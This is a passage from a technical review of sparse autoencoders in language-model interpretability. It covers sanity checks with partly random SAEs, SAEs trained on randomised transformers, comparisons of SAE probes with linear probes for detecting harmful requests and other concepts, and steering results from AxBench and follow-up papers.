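In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test how much an SAE can miss even when its reconstruction is good. They put 3,200 random features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. This is harder than most earlier artificial tests, which had about twice as many features as dimensions. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

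In one version, all the features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK latent. In the other version, which is closer to what researchers observe in language models, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

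Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so the percentages understate how much of the activity an SAE accounts for. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed very little of the activity. But the rare features may be the ones that matter for conceptual discovery, because a researcher is more likely to have thought of the common ones already.

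It's also debatable whether reconstruction looked good in this experiment. The artificial data contain no noise, so the true features with the right activation values would explain all of the variance, and 71% was a sign that something was missing. A single-layer encoder might not be able to find the right values, though, even if the decoder had the right directions. For a language model, nobody knows the highest possible figure, so 71% would be much harder to interpret.

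The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because the two designs are so alike. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves fewer ways for training to find an alternative to the true features. TopK also did best when they trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where the features are related to one another. But it showed no such advantage in their experiments on a real language model, and they think its success may result from the simplified data.

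### Scoring SAEs that are partly random

On a language model, researchers can't count recovered features. Korznikov and colleagues instead prevented parts of an SAE from learning and checked whether its scores fell. They used three handicaps:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Every latent's direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
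- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the decoder and the threshold above which a latent is active.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. A JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and at that early point most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers thought SAEs might do well mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

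The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares a normal SAE with a handicapped one, but the handicapped scores come from more than one version. The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the normal SAE. The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing (the RAVEL test), against 0.72. The interpretability scores were 0.87 for the handicapped SAE and 0.90 for the normal one. The 0.87 is presumably also for the soft-frozen decoder, since the detailed results give that version 0.88.

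No single handicapped SAE matched the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on sparse probing, about the same as the 65% that SAEBench reports for probing a single entry of the activation list without an SAE. With five latents instead of one, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. The frozen encoder scored 0.64 on both sparse probing and editing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds for each SAE. The best handicapped SAE on each score nearly matched the trained SAE, but picking the best one each time makes the handicapped SAEs look better than any one of them was overall.

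Noise probably explains some of the ties. The gap of 0.03 on sparse probing is smaller than the difference Chanin found reliable for a single run, and a test that can't separate two good SAEs may also fail to separate a good one from a mediocre one. Other ties come from tasks where even the trained SAE failed. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would leave the other facts unchanged. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the handicapped ones 0.49 to 0.51, so these scores are almost no evidence about whether any of them had learned real concepts.

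### How random the partly random SAEs were

The soft-frozen decoder is much less restricted than its name suggests. Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction and *u* any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This direction also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to *r*, which the rule allows, and 0.6 to *u*. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so nearly every direction is almost at right angles to *r*. Every latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any concept, which is around 30 times the chance level.

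Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any latent starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept's direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must do well by efficiently combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation shows that no latent can point straight at the concept, but the latents could still have learned something about it, because a latent with a similarity of 0.6 is substantially aligned with the concept.

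Their own follow-up experiment suggests that this freedom matters. They tightened the rule from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, and the fully frozen decoder is the strictest case. All the SAEs in this table are BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 on the middle layer, and started from directions drawn evenly from the whole space. The second column shows the highest similarity a latent can reach to a direction at right angles to its start, calculated as above.

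| Required similarity to random start | Reachable similarity to a concept | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the editing score fell little between the 0.8 and 0.95 settings. But even at the strictest setting, a latent could still reach a similarity of 0.31, about 15 times the chance level. When the decoder could not learn at all, the editing score fell most of the way to 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing. Most likely, good editing needs learned directions, but they don't have to be very accurate.

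Sparse probing doesn't follow this pattern, and the frozen decoder did slightly better on it than the soft-frozen one. This makes sense because sparse probing and automated interpretability don't use the decoder. They depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that almost every latent had the wrong one. Sparse probing with five latents stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to zero.

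So freezing the decoder can lower these two scores only indirectly. The encoder in this experiment learned all of its roughly 170 million weights from the language model's activations. In the version that scored 0.69, even the decoder's directions partly reflected those activations, because the researchers drew them at random from a distribution with the same covariance, which favours the directions along which the activations vary most.

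A completely untrained SAE does clearly worse. Chanin replaced all the weights of a Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted its threshold to keep L0 the same, and all six audited scores fell. Sparse probing dropped from 0.86 to 0.74, and automated interpretability dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". The sparse probing score is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because an SAE with many thousands of latents will contain some that happen to be more active on, say, French text, and sparse probing picks those out. A reader who didn't know that random SAEs can score this high could mistake one for a weak but working SAE.

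These objections narrow Korznikov and colleagues' result but don't refute it. The soft-frozen SAE had directions that could not closely match any concept, but its latents were about as easy to describe as those of an ordinary SAE, and it edited facts just as well. Neither score, then, justifies treating a latent's direction as the model's own direction for a concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

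### SAEs trained on random language models

Another control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, January 2025) describes training SAEs on models that have learned nothing. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title is more explicit that the scores are at fault.

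The researchers used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and in another they did the same but kept the token embeddings. They also used the models before any training. Finally, they ran the trained models with a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so two occurrences of the word "small" had unrelated embeddings. There was no reason to expect readable latents in this last version, which made it a useful check on the scoring.

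They scored 100 latents from each SAE using a form of automated interpretability in which a judge decides whether marked tokens activated the latent. On the largest model, scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained one, except that the version with ever-changing embeddings scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and randomised versions. The gap was wider on the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

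The latents themselves differed. In a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded to the token "Stark". The passages that most activated it were about Starkville in Mississippi, a lighting designer at Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Its automatic description was inaccurate, referring instead to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Other latents from random models responded to "small", "tasks" or "papers".

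A random network still gives similar activations to the same token in different sentences, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. Heap and colleagues also point out that random weights can preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. If an activation list *x* is a sum of a few directions, *x = Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*, which is a sum of equally few directions with the same values *z*. They found some signs in artificial data that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, but they do not establish which effect explains their main results.

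To measure the difference between the latents, they calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages, the spread is the entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone is not evidence that a latent represents a concept, since the latents from the version with ever-changing embeddings had high entropy and made no sense. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their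 descriptions. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference, because a latent for one word is at least as easy to describe as a latent for an idea.

This agrees with SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B, where automated interpretability scores also barely differed between the real model and a random copy. The random copy scored higher on TPP in that comparison, which is less puzzling given TPP's results in Chanin's audit.

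### From a failed score to a missing concept

It is tempting to conclude from these controls that SAEs find nothing real. Bayes' rule shows why that doesn't follow. For any score,

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score if the concepts are real) / P(score if they are not)

A control estimates how likely a good score is when the SAE hasn't found real concepts. If SAEs from a random model score about as well as SAEs from a trained one, a good score is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds that the concepts are real about the same. A good score would count against real concepts only if it were *less* likely when the concepts are real, and none of the experiments on language models found that for interpretability, sparse probing or editing. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned.

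The artificial data support a stronger conclusion, because Korznikov and colleagues could compare the latents with the true features and see that most of the features were missing. This is direct evidence that the SAEs failed, but only for activations with independent features and 32 times as many features as dimensions. Heap and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on easier artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Nobody knows which of these two datasets a language model's activations resemble more.

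A score is better evidence when it differs between an SAE and its control, but it still supports only a fairly modest conclusion. The higher sparse probing scores on the real Pythia-1B show that the SAE picked up something the model had learned, but not that its latents match the model's own categories, since many different sets of latents could carry the same information. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each score separately.

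How much this matters depends on what the SAE is for. A team that only wants to edit facts in Gemma-2-2B need not care that a soft-frozen SAE scores 0.73 and an ordinary one 0.72, since either will work. A researcher who reads labels to learn what a model represents has more reason to worry, because labels can look good on average even when there is nothing learned for them to describe. But she can read the passages behind the particular latent that interests her, which would have been immediately revealing in the "Stark" case, and test her interpretation on new text rather than rely on the average.

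## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods when the concept is known in advance?

Someone who needs a detector for harmful requests doesn't have to settle whether an SAE's latents are the model's real concepts. They can build one detector from latents and another without them, and see which makes fewer mistakes. In theory, the SAE-based detector is unlikely to do better, because an SAE computes its latents from the same activations that a linear probe reads and loses some information in the process.

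Researchers hoped that SAEs would help where a linear probe is likely to learn the wrong thing. A linear probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B has roughly 3,500 weights, so it can easily fit accidental patterns when the training examples are few or unrepresentative. A probe limited to a few SAE latents can fit far fewer patterns, and if the latents represent meaningful concepts, the ones it uses should still be relevant on new data. The main experiments therefore tested probes on unfamiliar data, or trained them on few examples or wrong labels.

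### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused. The training data mixed harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safety training, and put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words.

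This gave them 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 OOD examples came mostly from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from the training data. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of varying strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the OOD test harder.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data.

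Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best one from an improved SAE came close to the linear probe on OOD data in some cases. Probes with more latents did fit the training data. The researchers say in their summary that this takes about 20 latents, but their detailed results show that five close most of the gap. These probes were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind as the training data but noticeably worse on the OOD set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

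The SAEs may have lagged behind the linear probe because they came from the Gemma Scope collection and had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. The researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the probes' training prompts made no significant difference.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see how much relevant information the SAE had lost. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the OOD set (0.039 after the extra training). A score of about 0.95 is still good, so most of the information had survived, but the missing part mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

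SAEs could hardly have beaten the linear probe in this experiment, because the probe scored 0.999. The result is good evidence that this task doesn't require an SAE, but much weaker evidence about tasks on which linear probes struggle.

SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. While preparing it, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe, which they were comparing with the SAEs, would presumably have learned the differences too and generalised less well. They think they could plausibly have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

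### 113 tasks under four kinds of difficulty

Any single task might be a poor test, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113. In one, a probe predicts whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used the base version of Gemma 2 9B and repeated their main tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs.

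They wanted to know whether somebody who already has good tools would gain anything by adding SAEs, and called their method the "quiver of arrows". The first toolkit contained five standard ways to train a classifier on activations, including the usual linear probe, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. The second contained the same five plus probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents. For each task, they picked the tool in each toolkit that did best on validation data and scored only that tool on the test data:

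benefit of SAEs = test score of the tool picked from the larger toolkit − test score of the tool picked from the smaller one

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance, because the method that scores best on validation data may do worse on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, selection by validation score picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

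Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, and their main test was under harder conditions. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure now picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average benefit was still negligible at every setting. They also tested the effect of randomly flipping up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels would be wrong too, they compared one SAE probe directly with the usual linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

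For the fourth difficulty, the researchers changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes again generalised worse. In English, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the latent, though it had the right description, was narrower than the concept and did not respond to the French phrase at all. On two of three tasks, dropping latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised scores by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were far smaller than the drop in scores caused by changing the data, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

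A fair objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from the last token at layer 20 for every task. They chose this layer because the baselines did best there. Another layer might suit SAEs better, and the best one could differ between tasks. But to be worth using, an SAE probe from another layer would still have to beat the linear probe from layer 20. A proper test would use validation data to choose the layer for each task, for both kinds of probe.

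Newer SAE designs did not change the result much either. The researchers tried eight designs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. The newer ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### An early win that disappeared

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the paper's two lead authors, had been more optimistic when they posted their first results as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" On more than 60 datasets, an SAE probe beat the best of five baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the labels, it beat the usual linear probe on about 40% of the datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise rates. They later wrote in a note added to the post that their results had become "substantially more negative".

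The change for small datasets is fairly easy to understand. SAE probes won by the most when examples were scarce, but they also *lost* by the most. Somebody who can tell in advance which datasets favour the SAE will benefit from a 35% win rate, but with 20 labelled examples she has to work that out from the same 20 examples. The toolkit comparison includes this step, and the benefit did not survive it. The post had also selected its SAE by checking which one beat the baselines most often on test data, which favours lucky choices. (It selected the best baseline on test data too, so this bias worked in both directions.)

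The reversal on wrong labels is more puzzling. Both tests compared the SAE with a linear probe, so a stronger baseline can't explain it. The later test used an SAE with about 16,000 latents rather than a million, included more datasets, and reported average scores rather than the number of wins. It isn't clear which of these changes mattered.

Stronger baselines removed an advantage that sparse autoencoders had in checking data for errors. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and in many cases it seemed to be right. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the verdict much more often than a linear probe did. But over all the sentences the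 two were about equally accurate, and when the researchers examined the sentences on which the probe disagreed with the labels, most of those were ungrammatical too.

Similarly, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They later found they could have learned this from the linear probe by running it on ordinary text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

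In a follow-up post, Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by promising results until they looked for a strong baseline. They still consider this kind of dataset inspection the best case for SAEs. It was much easier with latents that already had labels, and a linear probe may reveal only the most important pattern in a dataset, so it could miss a less prominent flaw.

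### Reading the whole prompt

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling, instead of relying on the last token. A latent that was active on just one suspicious word would therefore still count.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with 128 latents. On a random selection of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the baselines were still reading only the last token. Max-pooling the raw activations would not have been a fair alternative, because the individual entries of the activation list usually have no meaning of their own, and it works poorly. The researchers instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

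score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here *x*ₜ is the activation list for token *t*. The learned list *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines what the probe detects in it. When this attention-pooled probe was added to the baselines, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues report 60 datasets, though the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the differences come from a handful of datasets.

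Tillman and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, got a better result for SAEs on a much larger model. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, they trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and built detectors for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than linear probes on the last token, except on sentiment when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already holds most of the information about sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise.

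The SAE probes' advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar data. In two of four tests with a change of language or format, they generalised worse than linear probes that did equally well on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled probe, so some of the SAE probes' advantage may come from using the whole prompt. The DeepMind result fits this explanation, since max-pooling helped very little in that study. The DeepMind team thinks Gemma gathers the relevant information in the token that ends the user's message.

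*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares several positive and negative results and concludes that they need not contradict each other, because the studies used different classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens (pooling). It also warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling.

### Whether SAE probes are cheaper

SAEs could still be worth using if they were slightly less accurate but much cheaper. Tillman and Mossing's results support this when the alternative is asking a language model whether a passage contains, say, harassment. Asking the model requires it to process additional text, while a probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

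A linear probe has the same advantage and needs even less computation. On Gemma 2 9B it takes about 3,500 multiplications per token. Computing one latent in a JumpReLU SAE takes about as many, so a probe on 16 latents needs roughly 16 times as many as a linear probe. Both amounts are trivial next to the computation needed to run the model. Training the SAE takes far more. Tillman and Mossing used about 144 billion tokens to train theirs, although a single SAE can serve any number of tasks. They recommend linear probes when computing power is limited for both training and use.

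Tillman and Mossing also tested a hybrid method, in which they append a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and then train a linear probe on the model's activations at the end. This needed fewer labelled examples than the other probes and usually generalised well, but it loses their compute savings because the model has to process the question. A much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation did as well as their best methods or slightly better, though it was trained on a different, larger dataset.

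### Five hundred concepts from the SAE's own list

Researchers choose most probing tasks without knowing whether the SAE has a suitable latent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, avoided this problem by taking their concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote passages about each concept, giving 144 training examples and about 72 test examples per concept. Some test passages were deliberately misleading, using a related word in a different sense.

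Wu and colleagues compared how well different methods detect a concept and how well they steer, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
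| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones and uses the result as the concept's direction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

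The two SAE rows differ by 0.22 on detection. Wu and colleagues got the lower score by using the latent whose description had supplied the concept, and the higher score by searching for the latent that best separated the 144 training examples. The large improvement means that the SAE usually did have a latent that could detect the concept fairly well, but the published descriptions were a poor guide to which latent that was. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the low score.

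Even the better SAE result barely beat a classifier that only counts words, evidently because the passages that language models write about a topic contain a lot of telltale vocabulary. AxBench's detection test is therefore weak evidence of how well these methods detect subtle concepts. The results also remove much of the appeal of SAEs for known concepts. An SAE needs no labelled examples in principle, but here it needed them to be competitive, and a linear probe trained on the same examples did slightly better.

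### Detection in 2026

Results from 2026 have mostly repeated this pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on their artificial activations and compared them with SAEs by F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Noisy labels or badly chosen examples cannot explain that gap, because the correct answers for the artificial activations are known exactly.

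The pattern also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a model that analyses data from particle detectors. A linear probe predicted the model's error in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that property.

Other researchers have tried to build SAEs that work better with probes. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on which concepts the reconstruction error affects. For example, an SAE that loses a little information about harm can have the same total error as one that loses a little about style, but only the second is good for detecting harm. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises changes in what linear probes can read from the reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, this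 reduced such changes by about 11% without making the reconstruction worse. In a single comparison on a Pythia model, however, it didn't improve probes that use only a few latents, which suggests that keeping information in the reconstruction is easier than gathering it into a few latents.

*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces a design that does better than other SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks, but only marginally better on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. For someone with labelled examples of a known concept, a linear probe is still the better starting point, preferably an attention-pooled one if the evidence may be anywhere in a long text.

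### Steering

Steering is a different test, because a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be bad for producing it. In AxBench, the researchers add a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary instruction. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

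score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scores zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so one that is fluent and full of bridges still gets zero if it ignores the question. An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other ratings scores 1.5. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, then scored the results on the other half.

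Prompting scored highest, at 0.894. Prompting here means putting an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoReFT and LoRA, two forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters, scored 0.741 and 0.615. SAEs scored 0.165, behind difference in means but ahead of linear probes, which were among the worst methods at 0.098. SAEs therefore beat one simpler method, but linear probes are a poor choice for steering. Using labelled examples to find latents had helped a lot with detection, but it made steering slightly worse.

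### Choosing latents by what they do

This last result suggests that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. Labels usually come from the text that activates a latent, so they describe what it detects. In Gemma-2-2B, one early-layer latent was active on the word "primary". When the researchers increased it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a later-layer latent that promoted the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

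To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction should promote, judging by the model's final layer. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and increase the latent. The output score is the resulting change in

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, *r* is its rank among all possible next tokens, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. This takes only one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

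They kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and got the following results on AxBench's concepts for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The figures in the first, fourth and fifth rows are from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
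| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against AxBench's published scores. Their own rerun without the filter already scored much higher than AxBench had reported, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that judges the answers is inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed, while the other methods were tested on all of them. In a separate random sample of latents from Gemma-2-2B and 9B, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. Steering towards one of the missing concepts would require another latent or another method.

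Two papers from 2026 also present ways to choose better latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering towards it. Feature splitting may be part of the reason, and the paper proposes adding related latents to the selection.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model examines both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. The researchers tested it on 500 of AxBench's concepts, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and averaged the steering score over different fractions of latents kept. Their filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' output score, which suggests that the output score did slightly worse than no filter on this smaller model. The steering score was 0.140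 without a filter, so the new filter scored about 0.17. Prompting had scored 0.731 on the same model in AxBench.

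## What does losing to a linear probe show?

Linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE probes did, but researchers disagree about whether the SAEs were the cause. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar (OOD) prompts. Their reasoning depended on three things a probe can learn from its training examples: noise, which is peculiar to those examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data of the same kind but not for OOD data; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts of a familiar kind, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probes did, or captured less of the true signal.

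The team had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each of these had its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a probe restricted to a few latents should have picked out the right ones. The team now says it is much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe.

### Does an SAE have to lose?

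Some people think an SAE probe's loss to a linear probe needs no explanation, because an SAE's latents contain less information than the activations they come from. A commenter under the DeepMind post added that latents are "basically linear" and that an SAE probe can therefore learn only some of the rules a linear probe can.

SAEs lose information. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on SAEs, attributes the loss to the pressure for sparsity. Without that pressure, a wide SAE could learn to copy its input, which would be useless for interpretability. No classifier on the latents can beat the best possible classifier on the activations, because if *f* is the encoder and *g* is any classifier on the latents, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) is itself a classifier on the activations *x*.

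But a linear probe is not the best possible classifier, and the encoder is not linear. Suppose the activations were a single number *x*, equal to 1 or −1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A linear probe would fail, because it can only put a threshold somewhere and call everything on one side harmful. Now take an SAE with two latents:

a = ReLU(x − 0.5)

b = ReLU(−x − 0.5)

At *x* = 1, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is off. At *x* = −1, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is off. At *x* = 0, both are off. A linear classifier on these latents only has to check whether *a* + *b* is above 0.25. The SAE has lost information, since it treats all values between −0.5 and 0.5 alike, but it has made the useful information easier for a linear classifier to extract.

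An SAE could also help when there are few training examples. With 20 examples and about 3,500 weights, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. A single latent with a threshold can produce at most 40 of the roughly one million ways to label 20 examples, so it is much less likely to fit the labels by luck. However, the researcher also chooses the latent, and with 131,072 to choose from, the limit rises to about five million, which is more than the number of possible labellings. The real figure is much lower because most latents are inactive on all 20 examples, but choosing from a very wide SAE still weakens the protection against overfitting. Linear probes have some protection too, since researchers normally penalise large weights.

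So an SAE can lose information and still outperform a linear probe. Because it loses information, it is unsurprising that an SAE does worse when examples are plentiful, but this doesn't show that it had to do worse with few examples or unfamiliar data.

### Four possible explanations

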